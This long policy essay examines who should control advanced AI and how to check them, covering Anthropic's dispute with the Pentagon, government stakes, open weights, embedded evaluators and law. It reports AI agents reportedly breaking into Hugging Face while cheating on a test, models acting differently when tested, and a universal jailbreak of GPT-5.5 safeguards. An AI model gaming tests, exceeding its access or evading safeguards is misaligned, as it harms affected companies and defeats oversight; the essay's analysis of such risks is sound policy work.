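When Anthropic refused the department's terms, it was trying to check the government. The refusal was lawful, and it looks principled, because the company put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk and offered to help its replacement take over. But it was a weak check, because a company that withholds its own model can't keep AI out of a war if a competitor will supply it. Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers who never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, with safeguards that Amodei reportedly dismissed as "safety theater".

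The government's check on Anthropic rested partly on law and partly on power alone. Even Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. A ban on using Claude in military contracts is harsher, but the appeals court has upheld it for now. The order that every military supplier drop Anthropic entirely went beyond the law Hegseth cited. That order did not stay in force, because a judge blocked it and officials obeyed her for months even though they disagreed.

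Courts may be slower to help when a government says it is at war, and wartime is also when a government is most likely to want AI without restrictions. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

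The department and Anthropic both had a point about who should decide. Nobody elected Amodei, and Hegseth was asking for full discretion where the law may be out of date. Congress has a better claim than either to decide when AI may kill people or watch citizens, and a clear law would have left them much less to fight about.

### The June export controls

Export controls gave the government another way to restrain Anthropic. In June 2026 they cut off access to its Mythos and Fable models, though the government later lifted the controls. Caution about who could use Mythos was reasonable because the model has advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Yet in the spring, several agencies had been working with Anthropic on Mythos while other officials were still defending the claim that the company threatened national security.

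American export controls normally rest on a 2018 law that gives the executive wide discretion and exempts most of its decisions from the usual court review. Officials can impose or lift controls without a vote in Congress. So this check was certainly strong and probably lawful, but a company has few ways to make the government show that such a decision is principled. One test is whether officials would treat an equally capable model from a company they liked the same way. Lin could examine the Pentagon's emails and memos to see whether its reasons for the designation held up. With export controls, outsiders may have to accept the government's reasons without seeing the evidence.

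The controls also show how much power a state has over a company in its jurisdiction, even without owning it. This should somewhat reassure people who favour a national project because they think governments can't otherwise stop a dangerous model, but it is less reassuring for people who favour private developers because they are independent of the government.

### Government shares in AI companies

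A government can also become a part-owner of a company. In August 2025, Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his business ties to China. About two weeks later, the US government took nearly 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. Tan kept his job, although nothing about the past investments behind Trump's demand had changed.

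The president was acting as a check on Intel, a company that needed his government's money. Some lawyers doubted that the grant programme allowed officials to demand shares. The president's complaint about China ended in a share purchase, which makes it hard to see a principle behind it. The stake also gave the public little control, because the government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

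OpenAI has reportedly offered the American government 5% of the company. The company made the offer itself, so neither side is checking the other's power. A decent argument for accepting is that if AI companies take over much of the work that people now do for wages, a public stake would give everyone some of the profit. But the offer could also win goodwill from the officials who decide how strictly to regulate OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced it.

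The main problem with a 5% government stake in OpenAI is that it would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors, not the size of the stake. American companies already owe 21% of their taxable profits in federal tax, so once OpenAI makes taxable profits, the government will get a larger share of them through tax than it would through a 5% stake. But every developer pays the tax, so the government gains little from helping one beat another. Suppose a safety rule took $100 billion off OpenAI's value and added $100 billion to a competitor's. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of the competitor would lose $5 billion by passing the rule.

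If a government wants shares, it would be safer to take the same percentage of every leading developer and put the shares in a separate fund that regulators don't run. That would remove the reason to favour one company, though the government would still gain when the whole industry did. A tax that funds public benefits would achieve much the same without making the state a shareholder.

### When the holder and the check want the same thing

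People who want either companies or governments to hold advanced AI usually count on the other to restrain the holder. They can't count on this if the two have the same interests. If a regulator profits when a developer grows, the developer still has customers and rivals, but the public can no longer rely on the one institution that could order it to stop. Parliament was slow to restrain the East India Company while many MPs owned shares in it.

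An alliance between a head of government and a leading developer could be worse than a share purchase, because each can supply what the other lacks. The developer has systems that could do the work of officials and soldiers, but no lawful authority to use them against anyone. A president with that authority still needs people who will obey him. He could give the developer contracts and shield it from prosecution. In return, its engineers could train models to follow his orders, even illegal ones, and neither side would have a reason to report the other.

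They would also have a reason to keep the terms secret. The public knows what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic largely because the two fell out. In the lawsuit, officials had to hand over their emails and the memo behind the designation, so judges could compare the government's reasons with what it had done. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, there would have been no lawsuit, and much less would have become public. Open agreements, such as the voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, are less worrying because outsiders can at least read them.

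This danger exists without a national project, but a national project would make an alliance unnecessary because the president would already be in charge of the developer. Private ownership keeps the two separate only if the company can refuse the president and stay in business. Anthropic has done so thus far, with rich investors, good lawyers and customers outside the military. A smaller developer that depended on Pentagon contracts might have given in by the deadline.

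Forethought's *Paths to Extreme Power Concentration*, published on 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future at roughly 23%. Most of this comes from routes that involve a head of government, while routes with only a company leader account for about 8%. The estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence this century and that developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

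These numbers are one author's judgements. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate them, and another careful person could reach very different figures. They also depend on both assumptions holding. If there is only an even chance of that, the total for these routes falls to about 12%, which leaves out other dangers, such as AI systems that nobody controls. The comparison between the routes may be more useful than the total. If the comparison is roughly right, a law that restrained company leaders but let a president direct the leading developer would address the smaller part of the danger.

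## Spreading or sharing control of advanced AI

If neither a company nor a government can safely hold advanced AI alone, the natural alternative is to spread or share control among many holders. Spreading control means each holder can act without asking the others, as anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can. Sharing control means several holders must agree before any of them acts, as when two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile.

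Spreading control of advanced AI makes it harder for any one holder to dominate the others, but it gives every holder a chance to cause a disaster. Sharing control protects against one reckless holder, but the holders may block useful decisions or agree to act against everyone outside the group.

### One reckless holder among many

Suppose, using a made-up number for illustration, that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe alone, whatever the others do. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 0.3% for three holders and about 63% for 1,000. For 1,000 holders to be as safe as three, each would have to be more than 300 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

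This calculation applies when one holder can do enormous harm no matter who else has the same capability. The usual example is an AI system that could guide an amateur through making a contagious pathogen, because if one owner in a thousand releases a virus, the other 999 can't undo the release, however responsible they are.

Ordinary economic and political influence is different because rivals with similar AI can counter it. If 1,000 newspapers and parties use AI to write propaganda, some will lie, but each reaches only part of the public and the others can respond. If only one party had such a system, there would be fewer liars, but nobody else could respond as effectively.

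Good intentions don't remove the danger of spreading control of advanced AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that if several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, somebody will take it more often than is best, because the person who acts is the one who most underestimates the harm. *Unilateralist's curse*, an entry in an online reference on effective altruism, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

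Agreement rules reduce this problem at a price. Imagine five holders who each judge projects separately. Each has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and a 90% chance of approving a beneficial one:

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

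The top row shows spreading control, and the other rows show sharing it. Requiring all five holders to agree stops nearly all the harmful projects but also two-fifths of the good ones, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, requiring more of them to agree would help much less.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly support making people conform. The activists who burgled an FBI office in 1971 would never have got permission, and they exposed fifteen years of abuse. But they revealed documents, which is very different from releasing a virus. A rule could require agreement before anyone makes a pathogen without stopping people from reporting what their employers do.

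### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument against letting dangerous capabilities spread. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which today means more than 8,000 people. If each destroyed a city, civilisation could not survive.

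Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in important ways. At present, police can't reliably stop every individual, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have many different motives, and a few people would destroy everything if they could. Since nobody can change everyone's motives, Bostrom concludes that protection against the full range of technologies that could devastate civilisation would take both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

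To illustrate such policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

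Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection that whoever ran this system would have more power than any institution has ever had. He calls a surveillance system that is kept ready but mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism", and warns that a captured world government might never allow a better one to replace it. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. This would share control, but it would work only if those parties stayed independent even though one of them would presumably command the police.

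*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have come closest to causing destruction on the scale he fears. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that threatened its rule, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. The essay argues instead for fast, open research, which would produce defenses such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment.

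The essay is too confident that antidotes will exist and arrive in time. A new virus could spread worldwide before factories had made enough vaccine. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. This is plausible, but his main example is a character in a novel.

Governments can try narrower measures before anyone has to choose between plagues and universal surveillance. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting everyone buy a machine that makes it. This would make it harder for someone to build a virus, even with instructions from an AI system, and would keep everyone else's conversations private.

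### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights spreads control of it most completely, because nobody can take the weights back. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, wants to keep open models as close to the best private ones as safety allows, so that owners of private models have less power over everyone else.

Recent estimates suggest that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In cyberattack and defence, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives a newer estimate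 of six to seven months.

The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight.

Defenders with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in the software of banks and hospitals in the months before everyone has a model as good. This lead time helps less against pathogens, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system in half a year.

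Users can adapt an open-weight model to their needs, but they can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Some models have few guardrails to begin with. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, but it helped the testers with them and its safeguards didn't intervene, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

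Open weights do less to spread economic power, because hardware remains concentrated. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, but acknowledges that better AI has so far required more and more computing power, data and electricity. Few organisations can afford these. New laptops will be able to run fairly large models, but a company that wants to replace 10,000 clerks needs to run thousands of copies at once, while someone who wants instructions for a pathogen needs only one copy for an evening. Publishing weights may therefore spread the ability to do harm more evenly than the ability to compete with Google.

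Still, open weights have a political benefit. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer raises prices or a government orders the developer to cut the hospital off. Researchers can also examine the weights for a hidden loyalty, instead of only sending the model questions.

### Several rival developers

A handful of competing developers can keep a dangerous capability from the public and still offer customers a choice. But each can act without the others' agreement. If each developer had the hypothetical 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, three developers would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one over 20 years. Commercial rivalry might also make each of them less careful.

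The rivals' location also matters, because if they are all in one country, its government can order them all to do the same thing at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

Countries already share some control over AI hardware, though nobody planned this as a safeguard. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Dutch machines and mostly Taiwanese factories, so several governments can obstruct a project they fear. The United States and China are both trying, with good reason, to depend less on foreign suppliers. If either succeeds, other countries will lose some of their power to obstruct its projects.

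### Publicly owned AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier wants governments to fund AI models as a public service. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), he compares them to public roads and the postal service. A transparent agency would run the models, and the public would have a say in matters such as whether to train them on copyrighted books. Private developers could still build their own models, but to compete they would have to match the public ones on price, quality and ethical standards. The data scientist Nathan Sanders has also argued for public AI in essays written with Schneier.

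Switzerland has tried a version of this. In 2025 two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training data. Apertus is useful for research and Swiss languages but is not among the most capable models.

A public model gives a government another supplier, so the government can refuse a private company's terms or let that company fail. But it doesn't stop private developers from doing dangerous things. If the agency running it takes orders from the president, a public model also has some of the dangers of a national project.

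Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, proposes to avoid this by giving control to libraries and other civic institutions. Each would run a small AI system trained on local records, and the system would shut down after a few years unless the institution's board renewed it. She estimates that the full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Its yearly cost would be about 2% of what she says the largest cloud companies spend on infrastructure each year. That might pay for good local services but would not buy enough computing power to rival those companies.

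Prewitt suggests that people could also bargain collectively over their data, much as union members bargain over their work. A country's hospitals, for example, could pool their records under a trustee and use them to train a medical model that the citizens owned. This would give the group power in medicine, provided developers couldn't get equally good data elsewhere. Prewitt admits there are few successful precedents.

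### An international project

Governments could share control of the most advanced AI by developing it together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how such a project should work if very rapid AI progress might let the project overpower every state and become, in effect, a world government. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

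Forethought thinks this possibility favours a coalition of democracies over a company or a single government, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought describes the note as unfinished and doesn't claim that such a coalition would be best overall.

Forethought's most specific proposal is to give each country a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. One vote per person would instead reward whichever country increased its population fastest, possibly by counting digital minds as citizens. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. It also wants the arrangement to expire after some years so that members have to renegotiate it, as the members of the satellite organisation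 Intelsat did.

The majority required matters as much as the number of votes each country holds. Suppose the United States has 40 votes and five partners have 12 each. Under a simple majority, the United States needs one ally to win, and the five partners together can outvote it. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, the United States can block anything alone but needs three allies to pass anything. An American government would probably insist on the two-thirds rule. Its partners could then stop it from starting something dangerous, but they couldn't vote to end something already under way if the United States objected.

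Voting rules also offer little protection if one member can seize the machines. If every data centre were in Nevada, they would last only as long as the American government chose to follow them. Members would have to divide physical control as well.

Even if the members restrained one another, outsiders might not be able to restrain the project. A coalition would have larger armies than any single member, and it could include every country that matters for making advanced chips. Forethought recognises that fewer countries would then be able to threaten the project. It proposes giving excluded countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly so that they don't steal the weights or bomb the data centres. But it is hard to see what would make these promises credible once the project had no rival.

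A coalition of democracies would also exclude the governments under which about three-quarters of the world's people live. Forethought argues that expanding representation from one ruler to 100 million people matters much more than expanding it from hundreds of millions to eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to fear a worldwide vote, but they should do little to reassure a woman in Cairo whom the project could govern without her consent.

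The most ambitious precedent for sharing control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic facilities, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused because it expected the Americans to dominate the system. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

### What the public can decide

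Jefferson thought ultimate power was safe only with the people themselves. Elections are the main way they can use that power over AI, but governments and companies have also tried asking the public directly.

In 2024, when scammers were using AI-generated videos to sell fake investments, Taiwan's government asked 447 people to discuss how online platforms should respond. It chose them through a text-message lottery designed to produce a group that resembled the population. Stanger reports that many participants first wanted to force platforms to disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, new anti-fraud legislation reflected their concerns.

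That change of mind is a reason to be careful with ordinary polls. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This suggests voters would tolerate a slower pace, but people who answer in a few seconds have not considered which rules they want or what they would give up for them.

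Participation is weaker when the organiser can ignore the result. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the results performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias. Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on disability, for its next main models. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write workable rules for AI, but Anthropic still decided which ones to use.

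An open invitation also attracts people who are already interested. Stanger praises an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 people suggested what their area should become over the next 25 years, but only about one in 19 residents took part.

The public is well placed to decide questions of value, such as whether police may use AI to identify faces in a crowd, how much risk is acceptable, and who should receive the profits. A panel of citizens can't tell from discussion whether a model has a hidden loyalty, and it would be too slow to respond to a cyberattack. It can decide beforehand, though, who may respond and what they may not do.

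### What to spread and what to share

How widely people should hold a capability depends on how much harm one holder could do and whether the others could limit or reverse it:

| Capability | Better arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, advice and checking what officials do | Spread | One user's misuse is usually limited, and others can respond |
| Help with making pathogens | Shared among a few vetted holders | One release could harm everyone, and nobody could undo it |
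| Command of AI soldiers, or changing whose orders a leading model obeys | Shared | One person could use it to remove every other check |
| Finding flaws in software | Disputed | It helps both attackers and defenders |
| Doing AI research | Disputed | Spreading it helps reckless developers, and restricting it helps the leaders pull ahead |

When the concern is software flaws, delaying publication of the strongest models may be better than keeping them secret permanently. Defenders could use them for a few months before anyone published equally good ones. But many hospitals and small businesses take longer than that to update their software, and a government with early access could use the time to attack.

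It is hard to decide how widely to share AI systems that can do AI research. If only two companies had them, their lead might grow until nobody could restrain them. If everyone had them, one careless group could build something dangerous that the others had agreed not to build. People who mainly fear tyranny tend to favour spreading this capability, and those who mainly fear an accident tend to favour restricting it. The evidence does not yet show which danger is greater.

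A single model may have all these capabilities, which makes them difficult to separate. Stanger proposes requiring people to prove their identity to use the most dangerous ones, much as drivers need a licence, while leaving the rest open to everyone. A developer can check identities when the model runs on its own computers, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or remove it from the trained model so thoroughly that users couldn't easily restore it.

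## Designing checks on whoever holds advanced AI

Whether a company, a government or a group of countries holds advanced AI, somebody else has to be able to restrain it. There are four questions to ask about any check:

1. Can the people doing the checking see what the holder does?
2. Can they understand it?
3. Can they stop it?
4. Will the check survive if the holder wants to remove it?

A "no" to any one of these questions can make a check useless. Congress had the power to stop the FBI's secret programmes but didn't know about them. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of those who did so lost their seats within a week. The last question is the easiest to neglect, because companies and governments usually agree to checks when they have no reason to break the rules.

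### Checks that fail together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a safety committee, a security department and an auditor, and that each misses 10% of serious abuses. If they fail independently, the probability that an abuse gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one person appoints all three and they all miss the same abuses, the probability is 10%, the same as with only one check.

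Most real checks are only partly independent of each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chief executive controls all three checks, and that otherwise they are independent and each misses about 5.3% of abuses. Each check still misses 10% overall, but about 5% of abuses now get past all three, nearly always because he controls them all. Adding a fourth check that he also controls would hardly help. Letting somebody else appoint one of the original three, so that it fails independently, would cut the share of abuses that get past all three to about 0.5%.

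### Inside a developer

Staff sometimes have good reason to run a model with its refusals switched off, for example to test how much it could help a criminal. A chief executive could misuse the same version, so the company might require several people to approve each use. Forethought recommends security strong enough to keep even senior executives from using such models without authorisation, which means the chief executive's password alone must not give access.

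He could still dismiss anyone who withheld approval and appoint someone willing to give it. To make that harder, the company could give one of the required keys to a person he can't dismiss. It could also notify the board of every change to the list of approvers and wait a month before the change takes effect.

Stix and colleagues propose that developers give each employee only as much access to advanced AI as the job requires, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee its internal use. An AI company that accepted such rules would be following other dangerous industries. The rules they reviewed for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides commonly limit who may handle the material and require developers to share safety information.

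Records of who used the strongest systems, and for what, help investigators find abuse afterwards. Nobody could read the logs of a million AI workers, so reviewers would need AI to search them. The logs should go to an outside body as the systems create them, because a chief executive who can edit them can delete evidence of abuse.

Employees may notice things that don't appear in any log, but they need to feel safe enough to report them. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

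California law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. It doesn't extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators, though they may understand a technical warning better than a government lawyer would. Covering reports to approved evaluators would be an easy improvement.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

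In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on.

That may be true, but competitors were always likely to carry on, so a pledge that lapses when they do would seldom stop anything. Anyone could read and understand the old pledge, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone's permission. The new policy relies heavily on published risk reports, some of which outsiders have reviewed. These reports help people understand what Anthropic is doing, but they don't give anyone the power to stop it.

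A promise is harder to withdraw when it is made to somebody who can enforce it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI before they let it restructure. OpenAI can't drop those concessions simply by publishing a new version of its promises.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

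Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had started work. The six evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

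These terms are better than evaluators might have expected a few weeks earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it still requires some newer evaluators to get its approval before publishing.

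Another problem arises when an AI company pays its own evaluator, as Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators objected to such ties.

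METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. SE Gyges (2026) still answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The essay's more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR could publish a damning report, but it could not halt a model, and Anthropic could end METR's access the next day. Expelling the evaluators would at least warn everyone else that something might be wrong.

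### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share most things, as with a colleague | Apollo talks to approved staff and must involve OpenAI if others approach it |
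| Publishing | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally |
| Power to halt a model | None announced | None announced |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That was the main job Amodei had described, and Altman had promised to match him.

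Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and the paper calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to look for them.

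Evaluators may also fail to understand much of what they are shown. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator said the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Giving evaluators more staff and time would help.

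The public depends on the evaluators' judgment as well as their honesty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as a survey on how Anthropic's staff use its models. METR saw some of that evidence, but readers of its review can't check it.

### What the law can require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support that commitment. A president could pressure a company that broke its pledge, but Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and the Accord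 does not limit his own use of AI.

Some American states require more. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law adds outside audits, which a company can't cancel when it dislikes the findings, as it could with a voluntary evaluation. Who chooses and pays the auditor still matters.

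California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. Lawsuits under other laws can pose a greater threat. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But state laws may not last, because the federal government is trying to overturn some of them.

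The European Union has the strongest powers of any of these authorities. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand developers' documents and access to their models, and to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, though it has little power over a model that an American company uses only in the United States. The law exempts systems for military, defence and national security purposes.

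Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. A judge might disagree, so legislators should say explicitly that the word covers internal use.

Stopping a model is much easier before the developer has finished it. Barnett explains that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, but they can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a trained model. He therefore favours a legal limit on how much computing power anyone may use for training, and wants all large groups of AI chips kept in monitored data centres.

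Governments would have to keep lowering this limit because training becomes more efficient each year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at threefold, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Oversight bodies can't keep up with a government's AI unless they have strong AI too. Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

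Suppose a president's staff use AI to write 3,000 pages of emergency regulations in a weekend, including one paragraph that lets him postpone an election. A legislature's researchers could find that paragraph by Monday if they had a comparable system, but with a much weaker system or none, they might not find it until after the legislature had voted on the regulations.

The legislature should pay for its AI from its own budget and buy from more than one developer. Otherwise the president could cut off the money, or a company could cut off AI access for a committee investigating it. Courts and auditors need the same protections, as well as the right to obtain documents.

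### Teaching AI systems to refuse

Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and developers can try to train AI systems to do the same. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even at Anthropic's request. To judge whether someone is using power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and whether the person is acting openly and can still be held accountable.

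An evaluator may never hear of a plot, but an AI system has to receive instructions before it can do the work, which gives it a chance to refuse. But a careful plotter would divide the plan into tasks that look harmless. One copy of the model might list the army units near the capital while another drafted a decree for use in a flood, and neither would have much reason to object.

Training a system to obey the law is simpler than asking it to judge what is legitimate, but legal obedience works badly as a check on a ruler whose party can change the law first, as Viktor Orbán's could. A system that judges legitimacy for itself may get it wrong, so refusing to take part in a plot is much safer than trying to stop it by force, because people can overrule a mistaken refusal.

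There is little public evidence on how reliably models refuse to help someone seize power, but tests of other refusals are not encouraging. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards on almost any such request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

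Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model might therefore refuse to help with a simulated coup during a test but help with a real one.

Even a perfectly reliable refusal lasts only as long as the people who train the model want it to. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it, as it rewrote its pause pledge. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models. The company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, and a system for planning military operations could well be specialised.

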